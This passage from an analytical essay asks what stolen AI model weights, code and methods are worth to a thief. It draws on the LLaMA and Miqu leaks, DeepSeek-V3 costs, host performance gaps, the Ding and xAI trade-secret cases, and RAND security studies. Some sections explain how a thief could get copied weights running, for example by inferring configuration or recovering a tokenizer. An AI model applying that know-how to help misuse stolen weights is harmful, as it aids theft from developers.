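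Much of this help is available without theft, because AI companies sell access to capable models. Stealing weights adds most when the company has kept a better model for itself. METR found that unreleased models were behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Employees using the most capable one estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and they are hard to reconcile with overall progress that was less than twice as fast. People may overrate how much a tool helps them, or the work it speeds up may not be what limits progress. But if the estimates are even roughly right in relative terms, having models a few months ahead helps a research team a lot, and a thief who copied the newest weights would gain that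 lead.

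## What happens when model weights are copied

Stealing a developer's newest weights gives the thief a lead over rivals only if the copy works. Outsiders can check this in some detail for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek later used to build R1. The company published the weights, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company trained the model and how it runs the model for customers.

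### The parts of a working model

The weights are by far the largest part of a released model, but they do nothing by themselves. A released model also includes a short configuration file of design settings and a tokenizer, which is a list of pieces of text with a number for each. The network takes in and produces only these numbers. A chat template puts a conversation in the format used in training, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Running the model also requires code that carries out the calculations.

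DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, which lowers the cost of running the model.

| Part | In DeepSeek-V3 | What a thief would do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 671 billion numbers | Train the model again |
| Configuration | Settings such as how many experts work on each token | Work out most settings from the shape of the weights and test the rest |
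| Tokenizer | About 128,000 pieces of text | Use the developer's public version, if there is one, or decipher it |
| Chat template | A few lines of text and markers | Guess, test and perhaps not notice a mistake |
| Running code | Free programs can run it | Write new code if the design is unusual |

A thief who copied the weights without the tokenizer, the small files that convert text to code numbers and back, would have a model that reads and writes only in those numbers. Recovering the text would be like breaking a cipher with more than 100,000 symbols. The model could generate unlimited coded text to work from, so the task looks laborious but not hopeless. Thieves would seldom face this problem, because the developer's own staff need these files to use the model and usually keep them beside the weights.

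### What a copy saves

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, another word for weights, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Two rules of thumb give the amount of computation, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens:

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

generating one token ≈ 2 × N operations

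The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In training, the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much again and brings the total to 6. For DeepSeek-V3:

training ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

generating one token ≈ 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 74 billion ≈ 44 trillion tokens

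Training the model took as much computation as generating about 44 trillion tokens with it. This is three times the number of training tokens, because N cancels out. A service that produced 10 billion tokens a day would need about 12 years to use that much computation.

The gap in cost is narrower, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. DeepSeek found that when the model generates text, its expert layers spend more time fetching weights from memory than calculating.

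At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 671 gigabytes. They fit on an ordinary disk, and copying them over a one-gigabit connection would take about an hour and a half. Running them takes more equipment. The chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters, because the next token may need different experts from the last. DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so nine of them would barely hold the file. Two standard servers with eight chips each would leave enough memory for the computation. They would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year, at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes.

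DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of these chips and reports that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At the same price, that comes to $5.576 million, enough to rent the two servers for about 20 years.

The widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and the experiments on architecture, methods and data. It also excludes salaries, because it is a rental price for chips. DeepSeek therefore spent at least $5.6 million on making the model, and may have spent many times more. Someone who has the weights avoids all of these expenses, including those of the failed experiments.

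### LLaMA and Miqu

A leak is a useful natural experiment because the people who download the files have the weights but not the developer's staff, which separates the effects of the two.

In early 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers. The weights soon appeared on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them (Fortune, 2023). By 4 March, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, one user was running the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory and getting answers to questions.

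On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop. It uses quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. At 4 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model shrank to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter one to just under 8. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model from 2020, on most tests. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described running both LLaMA models on his laptop by 11 March. He found most of the instructions he needed in the project's notes.

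Over the next few days other people ran the small model on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, at 10 seconds per token, and then on a phone at 26. Willison reports in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that by 14 March someone had an older phone producing a token every second. By then another programmer had released an installer that needed two short commands.

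Fine-tuning came just as quickly. In *Alpaca*, published on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They estimated that reproducing it would cost under $600. In a preliminary test with single requests, the fine-tuned model behaved much like one of OpenAI's commercial models. The team was at Stanford and may well have had Meta's permission to use LLaMA, but the result is still evidence that fine-tuning was cheap for anyone who had the weights.

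These people had some advantages over a thief. LLaMA was small, Meta had published a paper about it, and Gerganov had already written a similar program for speech recognition. They also worked in public, so each could build on what someone else had finished the day before. A group that wanted to keep its theft secret would have to do all this work itself, or wait until free software could do it.

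The second leak involved "Miqu", a model with no public paper, which appeared on 4chan in January 2024. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it (Dataconomy, 2024; VentureBeat). It was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model.

By then outsiders had tested Miqu. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most tests, and that in one test it beat every model except GPT-4. So a degraded copy of a model its developer considered out of date was still close to the best anyone could download. Mistral had built Miqu on Meta's Llama 2, which presumably helped outsiders run it, because existing software could run models of that kind.

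### Hosting the releases of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, running another developer's weights had become a business. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, was measuring the services of four outside hosts. The median price for the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters and fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip, was $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.69 per million written.

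The same happened with much larger models. According to *Born To Be Agentic*, outside companies were quick to offer Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Hugging Face provides commands that users can copy and paste to start its successor, Kimi K3.

This is another example of black-boxing, which helps a thief when the stolen model resembles a published one. But running a stolen model would be harder than open releases suggest, because developers want their open releases to succeed and help others run them. Moonshot, for example, gives hosting companies early access to test versions and works with the programmers of the free software that runs its models, but a thief would get no such help.

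### Why the same weights perform differently

Even with that help, hosts often get worse results than the developer. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, discussed a test in which Artificial Analysis gave the larger gpt-oss model the same mathematics competition 32 times on each of several services. The median score was 93.3 per cent on six hosts, 83.3 on Amazon, 80.0 on Microsoft Azure and 36.7 on a service called CompactifAI.

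Azure scored low because it was using an old version of vLLM, a free program for running models, which ignored the setting for high reasoning effort and ran the model at medium. Azure fixed the fault within days, and by 20 August its service scored 93.3 per cent, like the leaders. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score.

Moonshot received so many complaints about Kimi K2 that it published a test, the K2 Vendor Verifier. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of requests to a host and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own service. It focuses on tool calls, the messages a model sends to make another program do something, such as search the web. A small formatting error makes a tool call useless.

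In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes one such failure. Across about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The engineer ran the same published weights on vLLM and got 218.

There were three faults. The worst was that vLLM left out the marker that starts the model's turn, so Kimi often continued the conversation in plain text instead of replying properly. A security rule in vLLM had discarded the setting that adds the marker, without an error message. The second fault was that vLLM changed the form of empty messages, which made the chat template print fragments of code into the conversation. The third was that earlier messages sometimes labelled their tool calls in an unfamiliar way, which led Kimi to copy the wrong format. Moonshot's own service relabels all tool calls before the model sees them.

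After repairs, valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 still failed, some because Kimi called tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

None of these faults was in the weights. An insider could explain each one in a sentence, as with the length of the wire in Collins's laser. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* draws the same lesson: "Weights are open. The knowledge to run them correctly must be too." It traces many of the complaints Moonshot received to wrong values for two settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

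A thief would find such faults harder to correct than the vLLM engineer did. The engineer could tell that something was wrong because Moonshot's own service performed so much better, and Moonshot's staff helped him fix it. Someone who had copied an unreleased model could not compare it with the original or ask the developer for help, and might conclude that the model was not very good. The difficulty would depend largely on what else the thief took. A copy of the developer's serving software would contain the relabelling step, the missing component and the right settings.

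More recent tests suggest that a careful outsider can get nearly all of a model's quality from its weights. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing commercial hosts with its own installation of the published weights, which it sets up by following each developer's instructions. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts matched this installation, and DeepSeek's own service scored only slightly higher. Results for GLM-5.2 varied much more. On a set of hard science questions, the worst hosts scored no more than half as high as Artificial Analysis's installation. These hosts had limited the length of the model's output, which cut it off before it finished reasoning.

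That limit saves money, and Artificial Analysis notes that hosts often give up accuracy for speed or lower cost. The differences between hosts therefore result partly from commercial decisions and overstate how much know-how the hosts lack. A government or company that had stolen a model for its own use would have less reason to economise.

### Serving many users

Two servers are enough for a small group of researchers, but a thief who wanted to serve a whole industry or army would need far more. DeepSeek reads requests and writes replies on separate groups of chips, with at least 32 chips in a reading group and 320 in a writing group. In a 320-chip group, each chip holds one expert per layer, and 64 of the chips hold spare copies of busy experts and the expert that every token uses.

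This arrangement takes continuous engineering. Some experts get far more work than others, so DeepSeek measures the load on its service and periodically changes which experts have spare copies, for example every ten minutes. DeepSeek also processes two batches of requests at once when the model is reading prompts, so that the chips can work on one batch while the other moves between them.

DeepSeek described all this in a few pages, which would save another team much of the thinking but not the work of building it. The 352 chips are about a sixth of the number DeepSeek used for training, and a service with many customers would need many sets of that size. Export controls or a shortage of chips could therefore limit how widely a thief used a model without preventing its use. A small installation might be enough for some purposes, such as helping one laboratory with its research.

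### The software around an agent

When a model works as an agent, its results also depend on the harness, the software that gives it information, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, shows how large this effect can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that people can always solve.

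ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, used two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations so that they fit in the context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
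|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different levels of reasoning effort, and at the same level the gap is 36 points or more. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with the maximum in the standard one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The better scores also cost less. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

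A thief with Astra's weights and a poor harness might get well under two-thirds of the model's full performance on a task like this. But I don't expect the gap to last long, because OpenAI has publicly said which two features matter.

OpenAI hides Astra's full reasoning from its customers, but anyone running their own copy would have that reasoning and could keep it. They would still have to write software to condense long conversations, and it might not suit the model as well as OpenAI's software does.

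The model could help with that too. In a third set-up, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board, searched for solutions and kept notes. The games also depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier, so the choice of harness may matter less for other kinds of work.

### What weights reveal about the recipe

Someone who has a finished model can examine it to learn how its developer made it. Weights reveal the architecture fairly directly, because they come in tables whose dimensions follow from the design. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists these dimensions for DeepSeek-V3. The first three layers are ordinary, while each later layer has 257 sets of expert weights and a table with 256 rows for choosing among them. A specialist could infer that one expert is always in use and the other 256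 are optional.

Eight of the 256 experts process each token, but the dimensions do not show this number. Without the configuration file, a thief could try different numbers and keep the one that made the model best at predicting ordinary text.

Training methods are harder to recover. DeepSeek needed to stop a few experts from getting most of the work, so it gave each expert an extra number that makes the layer more or less likely to choose it. The model uses these numbers when it runs, so a thief would have their final values and might guess their purpose. During training, DeepSeek lowered an expert's number by 0.001 after any step in which that expert had too much work and raised it by the same amount when it had too little. It stopped these adjustments for the last 500 billion tokens. Nobody could read that rule from the file, although a good researcher might invent something similar after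 seeing the numbers.

The learning-rate schedule leaves even less trace in the weights. DeepSeek raised the rate over the first 2,000 steps, held it steady until the model had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, reduced it to a tenth over the next 4.3 trillion, and finished with two short stages at low constant rates. Many other schedules could have led to a similar model. The weights also contain no list of the training data, though a model may reproduce pieces of it.

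RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) acknowledges that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but nobody appears to have measured how much. The Fogbank case suggests caution about working backwards from a product, since NNSA had old warheads containing the material and still struggled to reproduce it.

### Training a copied model further

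A thief may not need the original training recipe to improve a copied model. Mensch said Mistral had retrained Llama 2, a model it had not developed, so that it could start working quickly with a few customers. Outsiders ranked the resulting model, Miqu, near the top. ByteDance's researchers similarly trained Alibaba's base model to reason.

This kind of training can also cost far less than making the original model. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $10,000 at the assumed price. That figure understates the full cost of post-training because it leaves out preparing the examples, some of which came from another DeepSeek model. But a thief with the finished weights would already have the benefit of that post-training and could add to it.

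The version of a model that serves customers is not ideal for further training. While training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek kept a more precise copy of each weight, at four bytes, and two running averages that guide later adjustments, at two bytes each. Together these took eight bytes per parameter, or about 5.4 terabytes, eight times the size of the file that a thief would find on a serving machine. Alpaca and Miqu show that people can adapt a model without these extras. Someone who wanted to continue the original pretraining would have more use for them, and would also need suitable data and a sensible learning rate. A poor choice of either can damage abilities the model already has.

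A rival that copies a model's weights still needs a training recipe and computing power on the developer's scale to make the next generation of models, but it can use the copied model as the teacher in distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic can try to cut off a rival that does this through their services, but they can't once the rival is running the model itself. The rival would also have the model's reasoning, which companies often hide.

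### How quickly a copy ages

Stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps working. On the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September 2026, about five weeks after OpenAI published its advice on getting better results from Sol. Someone who had stolen Sol in July would have been far behind on this test by the autumn. However, scores on few tests have risen so suddenly, and Sol scored much higher with a better harness.

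Published models also catch up, usually within four to seven months, and a thief could then probably download an equally good one for free. A stolen model that the developer had not yet released would keep its advantage somewhat longer.

To stay ahead, the thief would have to steal again or learn to train models, but could keep using the old copy in the meantime.

Old weights can remain useful for a long time. When Artificial Analysis began its comparison of hosts in August 2026, one of the first three models it covered was gpt-oss-120b, which was a year old and still sold by several companies. A business that uses a copy to compete with the developer's newest product loses most of its advantage as the copy ages. Someone who wants a model for one task, such as finding flaws in a certain kind of software, loses much less, because the copy can still do everything it could when it was new. It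 may become less useful, however, if the people defending that software have improved.

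## AI thefts, staff moves and expert judgements

LLaMA and Miqu were finished models when people copied them, but two prominent American court cases concern employees accused of copying internal documents and code. Such files are useful only to someone who can build something from them, so the cases provide evidence about tacit knowledge only if they show whether anyone used the files.

### Linwei Ding's Google files

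Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centres. From the spring of 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial focused on 105 of the documents.

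The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They mostly covered the cluster engineering part of a training recipe. The charges did not concern model weights.

In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan to develop systems for training large models. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's system, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). So he was offering them his own experience, which they could not get from documents. But the job sounds much easier in a Zhisuan document: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors argued that he took the files because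 his own knowledge was not enough to get what he wanted. That is plausible, since one software engineer would know only part of what Google's chip designers and network engineers had learned.

Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer said he never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them. Prosecutors replied that he uploaded more files when investors asked for technical details. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google over ten years. But the experts were describing how much work the files could save a competent builder, and nobody had built the machine from them.

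Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but this alone does not show that the platform used Google's designs. By September 2026 Ding's lawyers were calling the company defunct. Its failure is weak evidence that the files were useless, because prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, when Zhisuan was about a year old. Iraq's bomb programme is hard to judge for the same reason, because outsiders stopped it before anyone could see how far it would get.

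In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. But the evidence about the Chinese government came from late 2023, months after the copying, and suggested only that Ding hoped to make money from it. On 1 September Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the partial acquittal.

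In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. The "or" means that the department did not have to show that Zhisuan benefitted. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing secrets.

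### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. According to the company's account, reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it.

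Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that by the time of a court hearing in September, Li was accused of taking xAI's "entire code base". If this is true, the theft would be more useful to a rival than Ding's, because a code base normally contains the exact settings that papers leave out, such as the clipping limit missing from DeepSeek's first R1 paper. An engineer who had worked at xAI from its early days could also explain why the code was written as it was.

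However, OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it obtained none of xAI's secrets, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* reports that she did so because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged theft or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

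xAI tried again, partly on the basis of a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. In June Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed secrets in the presentation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. An interview of that kind is a natural way for relational knowledge to pass between companies, and it may leave no file behind.

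### Why courts see the taking better than the benefit

Courts can convict someone of theft without deciding whether anyone benefited from it. At a hearing in Ding's case, Chhabria said the theft was complete once Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023. Prosecutors had to prove what he took and what he intended, but they did not have to show that Zhisuan's engineers learned anything from the files.

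A company's own computers record who copied a file and when, but evidence that a rival used the file is on the rival's computers, perhaps in another country. A company that sues can usually demand such records only if its case survives an early motion to dismiss, and xAI's did not.

Even full access might not settle whether a developer used stolen secrets. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler calls proof of use one of the hardest questions in AI litigation. It is hard to tell from a finished model how its developer trained it, and two teams may find the same technique independently. For example, ByteDance's researchers loosened the same clipping limit as DeepSeek before DeepSeek had published its setting. If ByteDance had recently hired a DeepSeek engineer, the similarity would have looked very much like theft.

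Measuring the benefit also requires knowing how quickly the rival would have progressed without the secret. Historians still disagree about how quickly the Soviet Union would have progressed without Fuchs's information, despite interviews with the Soviet designers.

The known cases of AI theft are not a representative sample. An employee who uploads files to an account in his own name is easier to catch than an intelligence service, and a company may not want to disclose a theft. The lack of a benefit proven in court is therefore only weak evidence that stolen AI documents are worthless. These cases also don't show what a government could do with a frontier model copied from a developer's servers.

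### Copying a model by asking it questions

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

By this account, the companies took answers but not the weights or the training recipe. Even the smallest of the three totals is large enough to matter, since Stanford's Alpaca team needed only 52,000 examples to fine-tune its model.

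But Anthropic could see only the requests, not what the other companies did with the replies. Some of the exchanges may have been tests of Claude rather than material for training. Anthropic also had a policy interest, because it cited the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China. Measuring how much distillation helped would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies can do.

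Distillation is more like apprenticeship than document theft. The new model learns from thousands of worked examples, so distillation can copy skills that even the original model's developer cannot put into words. But the engineers who run it don't learn from it how to train a leading model from scratch.

### What companies pay for people

The high pay that companies offer AI researchers suggests that documents do not contain everything that matters. In the summer of 2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind its rivals', offered researchers some of the largest pay packages ever reported for employees. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models, would receive more than $200 million over several years. The New York Times reported an offer of about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently co-founded a start-up.

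Meta's offer to Deitke would cost about $62 million a year. The company expected to spend roughly $70 billion in 2025 on data centres and other investments, so he would earn his pay if he made that investment only 0.1 per cent more productive.

Besides tacit knowledge, the price covers general ability, future work, the appeal of a famous colleague to other recruits, and the loss to a competitor. Neither Pang nor Deitke was working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google at the time, so Meta was presumably paying mostly for what they could do rather than for what they had learned at a leading rival. But Meta also hired a group from OpenAI and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new laboratory. Those recruits could bring experience of training leading models, and California law generally lets employees move to a competitor as long as they don't take their former employer's secrets.

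China's effort to build advanced chip-making machines is a better test of what former employees can take with them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory early that year. They had reverse-engineered ASML's machines, using parts from older machines bought second-hand. Some recruits worked under false names, and signing bonuses ranged from 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

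The prototype could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production.

This looks a lot like the British bomb programme. The veterans knew what a working machine should be like and quickly built a prototype, but they had trouble making components that specialist suppliers had perfected. The German company Zeiss makes the precision optics, so hiring ASML's staff does not bring in the people who know how to make them. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and missing skill cannot explain all of the remaining delay because export controls also kept the laboratory from buying new parts. Even with experienced people, sample machines and generous state funding, the laboratory had not produced a working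 copy.

### Why RAND began with weights

Court records and pay cannot show exactly what stolen AI secrets are worth, so much of the debate rests on expert judgement. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, identified 38 ways of attacking an AI developer and defined five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers.

Nevo and colleagues focused the study on weights because weights combine the results of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A thief who has them can use the model almost without restriction, including in ways the developer would block. Weights are also convenient to defend, because they are large files that a company can keep on a few servers and watch closely.

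That reasoning fits the evidence on copied models, since outsiders soon had LLaMA running on a laptop. But weights may not be worth more than methods to every thief. A government that wants to find software flaws this year needs a working model, while a company that plans to train its own models for the next ten years might learn more from the methods.

### Insights that leak in conversation

RAND's second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extends the framework to techniques and design know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction between present and future use, in that weights give a thief immediate capability, while insights help the thief build later models if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply them.

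They think that insights are much harder to contain than weights. An important insight is often compact, easy to explain and useful in many models. It may be present in code, notes, messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it, and it can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a glance at a screen. Software can at least try to detect a file of several hundred gigabytes leaving a company, but it cannot detect a researcher describing an idea over dinner.

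The study lists 44 ways insights could leak. Its participants rated human spying, careless staff and weak internal procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of ability, from amateurs to the most capable states. The main defence it proposes is compartmentalization, or dividing information, people and computer systems so that few employees know the whole method.

Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents he took, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. They argued from this that Google had not treated the files as secrets, but such wide access also means that a spy would have had many people to approach.

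Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' finding seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that crucial knowledge stays with the people who have it. Much of the conflict disappears once one separates Collins's kinds of knowledge. An insight that somebody can give away in conversation is relational. Judgement about when to stop a strange-looking training run does not leak that way, because the person who has it may be unable to explain it. The RAND study is informative about the first kind of knowledge but less so about the second, although its definition of insights includes "design know-how".

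The study is also limited as evidence because it rests on RAND's consultation of 20 experts, a workshop with some of them in May 2025, and a review of earlier publications. Twenty people can list possible attacks well, but their ratings are opinions about what is feasible, not counts of past attacks. People who work on security may also notice threats more readily than the difficulty of using stolen material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately let each developer decide which insights justify the cost of protection, so the study does not show whether a particular secret is worth stealing.

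### How much is an algorithmic secret worth?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that theft could "compress years of AI progress". They cite an estimate that, for language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that lacks the latest *m* months of algorithmic progress needs extra computing power to get the same result:

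computing power needed = 2^(m ÷ 8) times the leader's

| Missing progress | Computing power needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 8 times |
| 27 months | About 10 times |

Open-weight developers usually trail the leading developers by four to seven months. If they trailed only because they lacked the latest methods, stealing those methods would help them as much as having 40 to 80 per cent more computing power. This estimate is rough, because a shortage of chips may explain part of the lag, and one new method may be worth far more than an average month's progress.

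Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a far larger gain. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he named algorithmic secrets and model weights as the two things AI companies most need to protect, and thought the secrets were arguably more urgent at the time. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and argued that keeping their methods secret could give them an advantage equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. At the rate in the table, a tenfold advantage requires a lead of more than two years.

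Rivals kept up easily while laboratories published their best ideas, but Aschenbrenner thought they would fall behind once publication stopped. DeepSeek matched o1 quickly, which counts against this, although o1's release had shown DeepSeek what was possible. Aschenbrenner was also mainly worried about breakthroughs that nobody had made yet. His forecast could still prove right if a company found an important method and used it for a long time without releasing the model.

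At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said that spies were probably trying to steal them. He was asking the American government for more help, and nobody outside the AI companies can check the figure.

The sum is easy to believe for a large developer. If a company spends $1 billion on training, a short code change that saves a tenth of it is worth $100 million. The same change would save $1 million for a thief with a $10 million training budget. A stolen insight is therefore worth most to rivals that already have many chips, and they are also the most likely to find it themselves. The thief would also need to know which few lines to take from a very large code base, and a well-informed insider is the obvious person to ask.

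*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared AI with the Soviet bomb project. It argued that spying is likely to matter more if the scaling hypothesis is false, because progress would then depend on new ideas, which a spy can steal. According to that hypothesis, developers can reach very powerful AI mainly by training larger models with methods they already know. If that is true, a rival's main obstacle is getting enough chips, just as the main obstacle for a bomb programme is often getting fissile material.

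This argument works well for methods but less well for weights. If scale matters most, the weights contain the results of a training run that the thief could not afford, so stealing them is more attractive. The uncertainty about scaling in the essay is therefore a reason for a company to change what it guards rather than how much it worries about spies. The success of reasoning models suggests that both scale and new methods matter, since DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to a large base model.

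### Files, documents or people

In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, Chinese spies steal algorithmic secrets from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, more or less continuously. Stealing a model's weights is much more complex, since they are a file of several terabytes on well-protected servers. China steals them in early 2027, once OpenBrain has a model that greatly speeds up AI research. The scenario's security forecast uses RAND's security levels and assumes that OpenBrain is not yet secure against a determined state.

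The scenario is a set of informed guesses, so the theft in it is not evidence that such a theft would succeed. Its main contribution is a reason to expect weights to become more valuable over time. As models do more of the work of AI research, stealing a model comes closer to stealing the ability to improve it.

These positions lead to different priorities for a company with a limited security budget.

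| Position | What is most worth stealing | What to guard first |
|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | Weights | The servers that hold them and everyone with access |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Insights, in addition to weights | Conversations, internal documents and the number of people who know a whole method |
| Amodei | A few short pieces of code | Code and the engineers who know which parts matter |
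| Aschenbrenner | Future breakthroughs and the weights of later models | Research offices and computing clusters, with government help |
| *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* | Methods, if scale is not enough | Researchers and their notes in that case |
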